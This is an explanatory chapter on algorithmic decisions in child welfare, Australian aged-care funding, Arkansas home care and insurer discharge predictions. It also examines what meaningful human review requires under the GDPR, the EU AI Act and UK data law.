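### Rare harms and false alarms

Foster care is a questionable stand-in for abuse, but predicting serious injury or death directly is also difficult. These events are so rare that even a good model will mostly flag children who will not suffer them.

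Los Angeles County ran into this problem in an early pilot, which reportedly produced 171 correct flags and 3,829 false alarms. Only about 4 per cent of the 4,000 flags were right. A model can produce a result like this and still be right about 96 per cent of the children who are safe, so the low share of correct flags does not mean that the model was wrong about nearly everyone.

The explanation is the base rate, which is the share of all the children in question to whom the event happens. The share of flags that are correct is

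s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

where *b* is the base rate, *s* is the share of harmed children whom the model flags, and *f* is the share of the other children whom it flags by mistake.

Suppose that 250 of 100,000 reported children will come to serious harm, a base rate of 0.25 per cent. A model that flags 70 per cent of them finds 175 children. If it also flags 4 per cent of the remaining 99,750, it raises 3,990 false alarms, and only 4.2 per cent of its flags are correct. These inputs are invented, but the proportion of correct flags is almost the same as in the Los Angeles pilot.

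Now suppose that the same model predicts something that happens to 10 per cent of the children, and is just as good at it. It finds 7,000 of the 10,000 children affected and raises 3,600 false alarms, so about 66 per cent of its flags are correct. This is a strong practical reason to predict removal from home, which is common, even though officials partly create that outcome. Predicting a rare outcome that people care about more will overwhelm staff with false alarms.

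A flag that is right 4 per cent of the time still carries information. In the invented example, a flagged child is about 17 times as likely to come to serious harm as the average reported child. That could justify a phone call or an offer of help with childcare, but not taking the child away, because the authorities would remove about 23 children who were not in serious danger for every one who was.

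The person who reviews the flags can reduce this problem, but frequent false alarms make that harder. If 24 files in a row turn out to be harmless, she may well read the next one less carefully, even though it could involve a child in danger.

A model can also be badly calibrated, as in Illinois. In December 2017 the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the state's child-welfare agency was giving up a commercial program called Rapid Safety Feedback. The program had estimated that more than 4,100 children each had at least a 90 per cent chance of death or serious injury within two years. If those estimates had been right, at least about 3,700 of these children would have been killed or badly hurt. The program had also failed to flag some children who died. Because it rated thousands of children at such high risk, caseworkers could not use it to set priorities.

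### The dispute over using scores

The case for risk scores starts with the weaknesses of decisions made without them. A hotline worker can't absorb hundreds of pieces of data in a few minutes, and two workers may treat the same family differently. One Allegheny screener thought decisions had become more consistent since the county adopted its tool. Workers can also be biased. In the Colorado trial, teams without the score investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children, even after the researchers accounted for underlying risk.

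Supporters can also point to Allegheny's precautions. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) notes that the county had an ethical review before it launched the tool and an independent evaluation afterwards. Some families and child-welfare workers see considerable benefit in certain uses of such tools.

Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, compared outcomes across 121 counties in eight states and found that confirmed cases of maltreatment among investigated children fell by about 1 per cent after agencies adopted predictive tools. The decrease was concentrated among Hispanic and Black children and those at fairly low risk. Unlike hospital admissions, confirmations depend on investigators' judgement, so the fall might mean less maltreatment, fewer unfounded confirmations or more missed cases.

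Critics reply that the data are unfair before any model uses them. In *Calculated Risks*, Washington (2026) objects that the models draw on racially stratified data and operate in a system that already watches some families more closely than others. An Allegheny supervisor made a similar point about poverty, saying that a parent's records of public assistance don't mean her child is in danger. The county had already stopped using benefits records by then, but the model still used others, such as records of addiction treatment, that a family with private doctors may never generate.

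Families' lawyers also object that the scores are secret. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that neither Allegheny's families nor their lawyers were allowed to know them. Leo's mother can't point out that the 19 on her file comes from a stepdaughter who moved out years ago, because she has never seen the score. In 2023 the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was looking into complaints that the tool could discriminate against people with disabilities. One reason for this concern is that records of mental-health treatment may lead the model to rate a parent who sought help as a greater risk than one who did not.

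The county could answer some of these objections without abandoning the tool, for instance by showing parents the score and the records behind it once an investigation begins. It would be harder to satisfy someone who thinks officials should judge a family only on what it is accused of doing now. Several of Allegheny's staff take roughly this view. They see their job as finding out whether a child is safe today, not predicting whether officials might remove him within two years. The Colorado results suggest that a family's history can help people understand a current allegation, but they don't show whether it is fair to hold that history against a parent.

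Oregon had built a screening tool inspired by Allegheny's but dropped it in 2022, a few weeks after the Associated Press reported on the racial gap between the Allegheny tool's advice and the staff's decisions. The state replaced it with a more structured procedure for human decisions. This removed the risk of a model adding its own bias, but human screeners can produce racial gaps without a model, as Allegheny's did before 2016.

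New York City scores families later, once they are already under investigation. According to a 2025 investigation by The Markup, a technology news organisation, the city's children's services agency uses a model with 279 variables and gives the highest-risk cases extra scrutiny. The variables include the mother's age and the family's neighbourhood. A mother cannot change her age and often has little control over where she lives. Reviewers could decide to give these factors no weight, but only if the agency tells them which factors raised the score.

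The federal government may now help these tools spread. In 2026 the Administration for Children and Families, part of the US health department, published a funding notice (HHS-2026-ACF-ACYF-CA-0037) for predictive tools in child welfare. The notice only invites applications, so it does not show that any agency has received money. If grants follow, the government could require each agency to hide the score for some families, chosen at random, during the first year or two, as the Colorado county did. This would cost little compared with building a model, and hospital records could then show whether children were any safer in the places that bought one.

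## Algorithms that set care for older people

Since 1 November 2025, software has set how much public money an older person in Australia receives for ongoing help at home under a programme called Support at Home. The aged-care assessor who interviewed the person can't override the result, even if she is sure it is wrong. Allegheny's hotline staff, by contrast, could decide against a high score as long as they gave their reasons.

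The government set up Support at Home partly to help more people stay out of nursing homes. In a *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026), the Inspector-General of Aged Care wrote that the programme's settings were "all too often accelerating decline", and listed long waits, co-payments, rising prices and flaws in the assessment tool among the causes. It is hard to say how much harm the software has done by itself, because a person who gets worse at home may have received too little funding, waited too long for it, or been unable to afford the co-payments.

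### From an interview to a funding level

An assessor visits or phones the applicant, asks about her health, mobility and circumstances, and enters the answers in a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool. The questionnaire contains 11 clinical instruments, which are short tests or sets of questions that researchers have validated separately. One scores how well a person moves, and others cover memory, incontinence and depression. The assessor uses only those relevant to the applicant's situation.

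Two algorithms then process the answers, as SocialMag explains in *Aide à domicile* (2026). One sets the funding level and the other the applicant's priority in the queue. A mistake in either can leave someone without help. One family complained that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease and considerable needs, faced a wait of ten to eleven months.

The funding algorithm has three layers, according to internal documents that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law. The first covers what the person can do for herself, and the second how much of the help she needs she already has. The third adds "compounding factors", which make her situation more complex than that of someone with similar abilities and help. The Aged Care Rules 2025 spell out the first two layers but omit the regression equations that make up the third.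 These equations are formulas with weights estimated from data, so part of the tool is closer to a statistical model, although the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) calls it a "rules-based algorithm" in *Aged Care Single Assessment System*.

In the second layer, an assessor can record that a daughter does the shopping, which Mrs Dunn's form left out. But if the daughter's help lowers the funding level, it will be too low as soon as she moves away.

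An official called an assessment delegate issues the formal decision, but for ongoing home support the delegate has to approve the level the software produced. The applicant therefore receives a decision in a person's name, though nobody involved could have reached a different level from the same answers.

The eight funding levels range from 10,731 to 78,106 Australian dollars a year. An error of one level raises or lowers a person's funding by about 5,300 to 20,000 dollars a year, as Hindustan Times reports in *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. If an hour of care costs 100 dollars, the smaller sum pays for about one hour a week and the larger for nearly four. Even the smaller loss can be serious, since someone who needs level 2 but gets level 1 loses about a third of her budget.

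### How small errors could add up

Each of the 11 instruments sometimes gives a wrong result, and the same article warns that these errors compound when the tool combines them. Suppose each instrument is right for 95 per cent of people, and an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all 11 are right for a given person is 0.95 multiplied by itself 11 times:

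0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.57

About 43 per cent of people would then have at least one wrong result in their assessment, even though each instrument looks reliable on its own.

This is only an illustration, and it doesn't mean the algorithm gives 43 per cent of people the wrong funding. The 95 per cent figure is invented, and most people don't take all 11 tests. With three tests, the chance that all are right rises to 86 per cent. Errors are also unlikely to be independent. A woman who is exhausted on the day of the visit may do badly on both the mobility test and the memory test. With 11 tests, the share of applicants with no errors could range from 45 per cent, if no two errors fell on the same person, to 95 per cent, if all the errors fell on the same people.

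Not every error changes the result, because a slightly wrong score often leaves the person at the same level. Two errors can also cancel out, for instance when one makes a man look more mobile than he is and another makes him look more forgetful.

To find the real error rate, researchers would have to compare the levels with evidence from outside the tool. According to the Hindustan Times article, the best method is to assess many people, record what care they need, and then check whether people at each level do well on the services they get. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this for the Australian tool. Its developers instead asked experts to estimate, from the answers, how much support a person would need. Experts can disagree about such estimates, and an algorithm fitted to them can at best reproduce the experts' typical opinion, so researchers can't tell from it whether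 a person at level 3 manages to eat and wash.

### How assessors lost the override

The department started collecting data for the algorithm in April 2023, in a three-month trial that produced 22,002 assessments. It hired the consulting firm Taylor Fry to judge whether these data were good enough to build a classification system.

In a review that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released, the consultants found that fewer than 3 per cent of the 22,002 participants, or fewer than about 660 people, had completed each of the scales for incontinence and depression. This is probably because most people showed no sign of these problems. Even so, the trial offers much less evidence on how incontinence affects a person's care than its size suggests. Assessors also rarely used the memory tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them how important the tests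 were.

Taylor Fry said it was prudent to run a system of this kind for a period without letting it affect funding directly. The firm had mainly considered whether the data would suit a system working alongside human funding assessments in 2024–25. It noted that the department might keep a person in charge of the final funding decision, and described this as an important limit on its opinion. It did not examine the model or assess whether the system would work well enough to replace a human decision-maker, as both were outside its remit. It urged the department not to rely on its review alone.

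Department officials have answered doubts about the algorithm by pointing out that it draws on more than 22,000 assessments. But Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that a Senate hearing revealed the algorithm had not been trialled before it was introduced. Both statements can be true, because assessors tried out the questionnaire and collected the data in 2023, and the department built the final classification rules afterwards.

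According to Liao, early guidance said assessors would be able to override the software. On 31 October 2025, the day before Support at Home began, the department released a new edition of its assessment manual that ruled this out for ongoing home support. Assessors may still override the software to recommend a nursing home or one of several short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care, but they may not move someone from level 3 to level 4 of home support.

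Officials expected objections and prepared answers for the organisations that employ assessors. One question was how anyone could know the algorithm would be right once assessors could no longer apply their clinical judgement to its result. The suggested answer was that assessors would still use their judgement when filling in the questionnaire, and that the department would monitor the results. Another answer confirmed that assessors could not override the level for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people either, but said they should consider using culturally appropriate tests. The software still had an override button for the permitted cases, and the department planned to check who used it and follow up improper uses with the assessor's employer.

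The department says it had no choice, because rule 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules prescribes the criteria for each level and does not let assessors assign a different level. Scarr (2026), an opposition senator on the committee that examines such rules, disputes this in *Senate Speech*, where he told the Senate that rule 81-10 does not mention overrides. Even if his account of the wording is accurate, a rule can exclude overrides without mentioning them. If the law places everyone who meets certain criteria at level 3, an official who grants one of them level 4 breaks it. However, the department wrote the rule, so its argument explains why assessors had to follow the algorithm in November 2025 but not why the government wanted them to.

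### What the requests for review can show

People who disagree with their level have 28 days to ask the department to reconsider it. Liao reports 989 requests between November 2025 and about June 2026, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the previous system. The monthly rate rose roughly tenfold.

By early June the department had closed 606 of the 989 cases. It confirmed the original decision in 92 and changed or cancelled it in 132. Applicants withdrew another 215 requests, and the department found that 102 had no legal standing. These figures add up to 541, which leaves 65 closed cases unexplained.

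Reviewers thus changed 59 per cent of the decisions they are known to have confirmed or changed. This share is high, but it isn't the algorithm's error rate. People are more likely to ask for a review when they have good reason to think a decision is wrong, which pushes the share up. Other people with wrong decisions never ask, because they are too ill or don't know they can. A change on review also doesn't show whether the algorithm was at fault or the assessor entered something incorrectly.

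The department attributes wrong results to assessors' answers, The Medical Republic reports in *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. It may be right in some cases. But if the legal criteria fix the level for each set of answers, a reviewer can correct wrong answers but cannot otherwise change the level. A review would then not help someone whose answers are accurate but whose level is still too low.

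Such rules also give assessors a reason to adjust the answers, as Wisconsin's caseworkers did to keep foster families out of financial trouble. An Australian assessor who thinks a man needs level 5 can't choose it, but she may be able to describe his balance as slightly worse than it is. If many assessors did this, the department would receive fewer complaints and conclude that the algorithm was working.

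Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, has more than 150 examples of older people who received incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Providers see clients regularly and are well placed to notice when funding falls short. But they also earn more when a client gets a higher level of funding, and they have little reason to collect cases in which the software set the funding too high.

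### The Ombudsman's investigation

In April 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, announced an investigation into automated aged care assessments. Two federal commissioners welcomed it in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) and called for human oversight, transparency and accessible reviews.

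The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his report on 26 October. He found that the department had run the assessment system unreasonably and that it had led to unfair outcomes. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that he believed officials had misunderstood important parts of their own rules and might still be doing so. He made ten recommendations, including changing the law to let assessors override the algorithm when it makes a mistake.

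Anderson found that the department had held no meaningful consultation on the current model, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relies on The Guardian. Earlier trials and consultations had concerned early versions of the tool and previous legislation, but the department described them to the public in a way that suggested they were about the current model. Anderson also called the algorithm a "black box" because there was no meaningful public explanation of how it turned answers into a result.

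A department official had written the opposite in an internal email a year earlier, saying that the algorithm was not a black box and that independent experts could examine it. The two were probably talking about different things. A statistician can easily follow regression equations, but an applicant can't check them if nobody publishes them. The obstacle was secrecy, which the department can easily end. It published some of the calculation rules on 6 October, but Anderson said it remained unclear whether these were enough for a proper independent check.

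He also found that the department had not enforced the quality checks in its contracts with assessment organisations or verified that all assessors held the required clinical qualifications. This weakens the department's defence that assessors' judgement protects applicants. It also complicates the case for overrides, because an assessor without clinical training may enter poor answers and her overrides may be no better.

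Anderson considered many of the algorithm's results inappropriate, but he did not test whether they were clinically accurate. His investigation covered law, administration and complaints, so it couldn't determine how often the software gets the level wrong or whether assessors would do better. He therefore recommended an independent clinical evaluation. His findings establish that the department introduced the system badly and that it can't show the system is fair, which is already a strong reason not to make the system's decisions final.

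### An override bill and a slower alternative

Opposition parties moved to restore the override without waiting for the Ombudsman. Their bill passed the Senate on 2 July 2026, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The Greens sponsored it with the conservative Coalition and independent senator David Pocock. The Nationals, who belong to the Coalition, claim in *Coalition puts the care back into aged care* that only the governing Labor Party opposed it.

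Under the bill, a qualified assessor could change a result if she judged that the tool had underestimated a person's needs or priority. Liao adds that decision letters would have to explain how the department had used the tool. Anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who believed the algorithm was wrong could ask for a new assessment.

The bill also needs the approval of the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. In the petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, campaigners accuse the government of blocking the bill there. A petition is weak evidence of what happens in Parliament, but the override had clearly not become law by late October, when the Ombudsman was still asking for it.

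In November, a Senate committee again asked for an immediate change in the law so that clinicians can override the algorithms at the point of assessment. This was one of 19 recommendations in its interim report on Support at Home, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. Senators argued that the software frequently underestimates need. Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) covers another recommendation, on what older people pay towards their services. They must pay between 5 and 80 per cent of the cost of help such as cleaning and gardening, so a person with the right funding level may still go without.

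The government has preferred to make exceptions while keeping the algorithm. In June it created a faster assessment route for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly underestimated the urgency of their cases. This helps people with that diagnosis, but other illnesses can also get worse faster than the queue moves. The Weekly SOURCE (2026) confirmed at the time that a separate "rapid review" of how the system sets priorities left out human oversight.

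In July the government announced that assessors could refer results to the department if they looked wrong. Liao explains that assessors could change the information entered, but the algorithm would still set the funding. Anderson doubted that this was enough. On 16 October the government announced a stronger form of review for some decisions. *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. Ministers have also promised results in the first half of 2027 from an independent review of assessments.

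The January route will be a real override only if its officials can set a different level from the same answers. Even then, it will start after the algorithm has produced its result, whereas the committee wants the assessor to be able to act during the assessment. For a man who may lose the use of his hands within months, an extra review could take up much of the time when help would do him the most good.

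### The case for a rule without exceptions

The government's main argument is that the algorithm gives people with similar characteristics and needs the same funding, wherever they live and whoever assesses them. When assessors decide for themselves, a man who presents his case well may get more than a neighbour who needs as much but is reluctant to complain.

Exceptions also cost money. Suppose a $40 million budget pays for 1,000 packages averaging $40,000, and assessors raise 200 people by one level, at $10,000 each. The extra $2 million would have paid for 50 more packages. Each override may look justified to the assessor, who has met the person it helps but not the 50 people who will wait longer. The Senate's bill would add to this pressure because it deals only with results that are too low.

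This argument is sound if money limited the programme, but it isn't clear that it did. Rebekha Sharkie, a member of Parliament, pointed out that the government had spent 1.4 billion dollars less than planned in the last financial year. At the end of June, more than 106,000 people were still waiting for their approved level of help. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, blamed providers for expanding too slowly and said that Labor had roughly doubled the aged care budget, to 44 billion dollars. According to industry figures cited by Sharkie, providers could have served another 30,000 people. If Rae is right, carers' time is scarce, and an override still takes some of it from somebody else. But if providers had the spare capacity Sharkie described, the government could have paid for many overrides without taking anything from people in the queue.

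Consistency also depends on the answers assessors record. If the department is correct that assessors' mistakes explain wrong results, two people with the same needs can get different levels of care because different assessors saw them. The algorithm removes variation only from the last step, turning the answers into a level of care. When the questions miss something important, the algorithm gives everyone in that situation the same wrong result.

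The government's case supports limiting overrides but not banning them. Unlimited discretion would probably bring back unequal treatment, so assessors should have to give reasons for an override and the department should watch for patterns. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the assessment tool, said she felt "fury" at its use as a prescriptive algorithm.

### Arkansas cuts home-care hours

Arkansas had made a similar change a decade earlier. Its Medicaid programme, which pays for health care for people on low incomes, provides home care to older people and to younger adults with disabilities. Until 2016, nurses assessed each person and had some discretion over how many hours of care to give. The state then introduced an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their assessment answers and gave each group a fixed number of hours.

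Some people lost a large part of their care. In 2018, The Verge reported on Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy who needed help to get out of bed and eat. Her hours of care fell from 56 to 32 a week, although her condition had not improved. Other people gained hours, so the change partly redistributed care, but those gains don't help someone who lost hours and can't reach the toilet alone.

The questions could produce absurd results. Kevin De Liban, a legal aid lawyer who represented people whose hours the state had cut, described an assessor who recorded that an amputee had no foot problems because he had no foot. The answer was literally correct but could lower his score.

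The software also contained unintended errors. According to The Verge, the company that installed it had used a version that did not account for diabetes, and had miscoded cerebral palsy. The second error affected hundreds of people, most of whom received too few hours. The errors were discovered only because lawyers challenged the cuts in court and the algorithm's workings became evidence. A nurse with the power to override the software might have restored some people's hours on the day of the visit, but she would have had no reason to suspect a fault in the code, so the software would have kept making the same mistakes about everyone else.

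The courts ruled on narrower grounds than the public criticism. In 2016, a federal judge found that the state's letters did not properly explain why people were losing care. In a separate case, a state judge temporarily stopped the state from using the algorithm for a group of plaintiffs, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in 2017. The judges accepted that the plaintiffs faced irreparable harm without their former hours of care. In May 2018, the state judge struck down the rule behind the algorithm because the state had not given the public adequate notice of the change. No court ruled that sorting people into groups by formula was unlawful in itself, or decided how many hours anyone needed.

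Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor who led the algorithm's development, described it as a fair way to divide a limited amount of care, so that people with similar needs would receive similar help. In his view, it was never meant to calculate how many hours of care a person needs to live safely, but many of the people whose care it set saw its purpose differently.

A formula can divide care hours fairly and still give people too few. Suppose a state sorts its residents perfectly by need and then cuts every group's hours by a fifth. The shares remain as fair as before, but people who had just enough care now have too little. Fries's defence therefore answers a complaint that one person got less than a similar neighbour, but not Dobbs's complaint that 32 hours were not enough. It also depends on the software sorting people correctly, which it did not do for those with cerebral palsy.

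A letter can present a budget limit as a fact about the person's needs, as in Mrs Dunn's county. If her letter said instead that the state only had enough money to give people in her group 32 hours, she could object to the legislators who set the budget.

### A predicted discharge date

Arkansas used software to divide care among people living at home. Another American program, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need care after a hospital stay, for example in a nursing home while relearning to walk. Its maker, naviHealth, became part of the insurance group UnitedHealth in 2020. UnitedHealth runs Medicare Advantage plans, which are private versions of the public health insurance for Americans aged 65 and over.

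The program compares a patient with records of millions of earlier patients and predicts, among other things, when she will leave. A past patient's length of stay is a proxy outcome that depends on how quickly he recovered, when his insurer stopped paying and whether he had anyone at home. If insurers ended some stays too soon, a model trained on those stays will predict short stays for new patients. The model may look accurate when these patients leave on the predicted date because their money has run out.

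The best-known lawsuit over nH Predict began in November 2023, when Gene Lokken's family and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. According to their complaint, Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. The insurer stopped paying for his nursing care after 19 days of therapy, although his doctors thought he still needed it. His family then paid roughly $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died the following year.

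The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the program's predictions in place of doctors' judgement and knew they were often wrong. The news site STAT had reported earlier in 2023 that managers told staff to keep patients' stays close to the predicted length, at one point within 1 per cent of it. If that is true, employees were formally able to recommend more days but had a strong reason not to. UnitedHealth denies that the program decides cover. It says nH Predict helps staff and families plan a patient's care, and that doctors decide cover according to Medicare's criteria.

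The complaint's most widely repeated claim is that the program has an error rate of 90 per cent. This figure comes from appeals, which patients allegedly won about nine times out of ten. The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal, so of 10,000 patients who lost their cover, 20 would appeal and 18 would win. We can't tell from the appeals whether the other 9,980 cases include thousands of wrong decisions or very few. But the insurer gave up or lost in most of the cases that somebody examined again, which is worrying for patients who are too ill to appeal, even if the overall error rate is unknown.

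In October 2024, the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported on how the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers handled requests to pay for care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealthcare, the insurance arm of UnitedHealth Group, refused 10.9 per cent of these requests in 2020, 16.3 per cent in 2021 and 22.7 per cent in 2022. Its refusal rate for nursing homes was about nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019.

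The insurer was automating parts of its review process in the same years, which troubled the investigators. But the figures can't show that nH Predict caused the increase. They count requests that the insurer refused before care began, whereas Lokken's family complains that it stopped paying for care he was already receiving. Insurers had also relaxed some approval requirements early in the pandemic, which may have made the 2020 rate unusually low. And a refusal rate doesn't measure how many refusals were wrong. The numbers justify a closer look at the insurer's files, which the lawsuit may provide.

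In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of the seven claims, mainly because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws the plaintiffs had relied on. He allowed the other two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty to act in good faith. He also excused the plaintiffs from completing Medicare's long appeals process before suing. The case then moved to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents. He did not decide whether nH Predict was inaccurate or whether UnitedHealth had used it to end anyone's cover.

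The contract claim survived because the insurer had promised customers in its policy documents that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions about their care. If the case reaches trial, the court may have to decide whether the insurer keeps that promise if a doctor signs off on a date that software predicted.

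## What counts as a human final decision

If a doctor approves a predicted discharge date without opening the patient's file, the insurer can tell the family that a doctor made the decision, though the family would probably say that the software did. Lawmakers who want a human to decide need a rule that distinguishes this kind of approval from a decision a person actually makes, and few current rules do so completely.

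### Five requirements

A person who makes the final decision needs both the power to overrule the software and the means to form their own view. Mrs Dunn's case manager makes the final decision about the hours of care only if the manager meets five requirements.

1. Authority to differ: she can enter 20 or 28 hours when the software suggests 14, and her employer doesn't punish her for it.
2. Information on the case: she can read the nurse's notes, find out what the form left out and see which answers produced the 14.
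3. Competence: she understands what a woman of 84 needs in order to live alone, and what the software can't measure.
4. Time: she can read the file and telephone Mrs Dunn if something in it looks odd.
5. Responsibility for the result: she gives reasons in her own words and has to answer for them if the decision turns out badly.

Managers can take away in practice the authority that an employer's rulebook gives staff, as UnitedHealth's managers allegedly did by telling staff to keep close to nH Predict's dates. Authority can also work in only one direction, as in Australia's override bill, which would let an assessor raise a result but not lower it.

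In *We may challenge consequential decisions*, the campaign group Privacy International treats human intervention as meaningful only if the person can critically assess how the system reached its recommendation and has the authority to reject it. If a risk score shapes her decision and she can't assess it, the group considers the decision automated in practice.

Amsterdam's Court of Appeal found no meaningful human input in how Uber dismissed drivers, according to *Everything, everywhere, all at once* (2025) by the British privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch. One reason the court gave was that the employees involved did not necessarily know enough to change the outcome.

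Time is the easiest of the five to measure. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time for even a qualified doctor to read a medical file. Cigna called the report biased and incomplete, and said the process sped up payment for routine tests.

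Responsibility gives the reviewer a reason to use her time well. Demanding it without the other four is unfair, because she would take the blame for a number she had no means of judging.

The time and competence a reviewer needs depend on the decision. Ten minutes may be plenty to decide on a bus pass, but far too little to decide whether to remove a child from home. The need for authority varies less, because a reviewer who can never change the result doesn't decide the case, however long she studies it.

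### Arrangements that fall short

A person who signs whatever the software produces adds only a signature to the decision. From the outside, her work can look the same as a careful reviewer's, because both approve most results. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to find out what she reads before she signs and whether she can explain a case without repeating the score.

**Review after the event.** An appeal officer may meet all five requirements and still decide very few cases. If the county sends out 1,000 automated decisions and 20 people appeal, the other 980 decisions stand without a human deciding them. Even the 20 who appeal are subject to the software's decision until the officer reviews their case. Appeals are a useful addition to a human final decision but a poor replacement for one, especially for people who are unlikely to appeal.

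**Human design of the rules.** The committee chose every weight in Mrs Dunn's points table, but it chose them for applicants in general and didn't know that her daughter was moving away. Missing such details doesn't matter for a minimum age, because no other fact about a 17-year-old's life could change the answer. But whether 14 hours are enough for Mrs Dunn depends on facts about her that the committee never saw.

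### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree (GDPR.eu, *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*).

An organisation may still automate such a decision when a contract with the person makes it necessary, when EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. An organisation can't base an automated decision on sensitive data, including health data, unless the person explicitly consents or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public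 interest, and it must have safeguards in place in either case. This limit matters to older people because decisions about home care nearly always use health data.

In guidelines revised in February 2018, the EU's data protection regulators rejected a literal reading of "solely" in Article 22, which would let any organisation escape the article by having an employee click "approve". An organisation can't avoid the article by fabricating human involvement, and someone who routinely applies a machine's output without any real influence on the result does not count. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines don't specify how much time the reviewer should spend.

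Courts and regulators also look at how an organisation works. Kiril Kalev and Danica Vranjanin, writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, list the criteria found in a review of European cases. These criteria include the chain of approval, staff training, internal policies, and the quality and timing of the human involvement.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, extended the article's reach in December 2023. A lender in Germany had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it outlined the method in general terms but kept the weights secret. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision.

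The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. Under SCHUFA's interpretation, the woman could have demanded an explanation only from the lender, which did not know how the score worked. The court also confirmed that Article 22 prohibits these decisions in principle, so people are protected without having to object first.

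### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, also thought the Commission wanted to abandon a general ban and make automated decisions easier.

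The German article *Datenschutz-Reform* reported in February 2026 that the first draft from the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, struck out the change. But part of it had returned by June, in an explanatory passage of the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). That draft restates the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, and explains that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

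The difference would matter more to insurers than to public bodies, which usually rely on legislation rather than a contract. An insurer could automate a decision on nursing cover even if its staff could make it. The separate limit on health data would still restrict the insurer, so the practical effect on older patients might be small.

The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament will begin once its members agree their own position, according to the Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The present Article 22 remains the law until both institutions adopt a text.

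### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard or reverse it in a particular case. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system has to assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

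This describes a person who could intervene but doesn't have to decide every case. Where legislators wanted a person to confirm each result, they wrote that into the law. For most systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, Article 14 allows no action until at least two people have separately confirmed the match. It has no similar rule for decisions about care or benefits. The legal scholar Ben Green doubts that people can do this kind of oversight at all.

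The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to judge whether someone is entitled to essential benefits and services, including health care. It also covers risk assessment and pricing in health insurance. It does not mention the screening of families for child abuse, so a tool like Allegheny's might fall outside the list unless a court reads one of the other categories broadly.

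These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for systems on that list, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. The new date comes from Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, which describes an earlier draft. The EU adopted the AI part of the omnibus on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

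### Britain's new default

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. They appear in the British version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The official copy of 28 January 2026 marked them as not yet in force, but the government brought them into force in February.

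Article 22A's test is clearer than the EU's. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying it must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about someone.

Failing the test has milder consequences than in the EU. An organisation may now automate most significant decisions if it informs the person and lets her respond and contest the result. It has to provide human intervention only after the decision, and only if she asks for it.

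Stricter limits apply if the decision uses health or other sensitive data. Either the person must explicitly consent to the use of all the personal data on which the decision is based, or there must be a substantial public interest and the decision must be necessary for a contract or have a basis in law.

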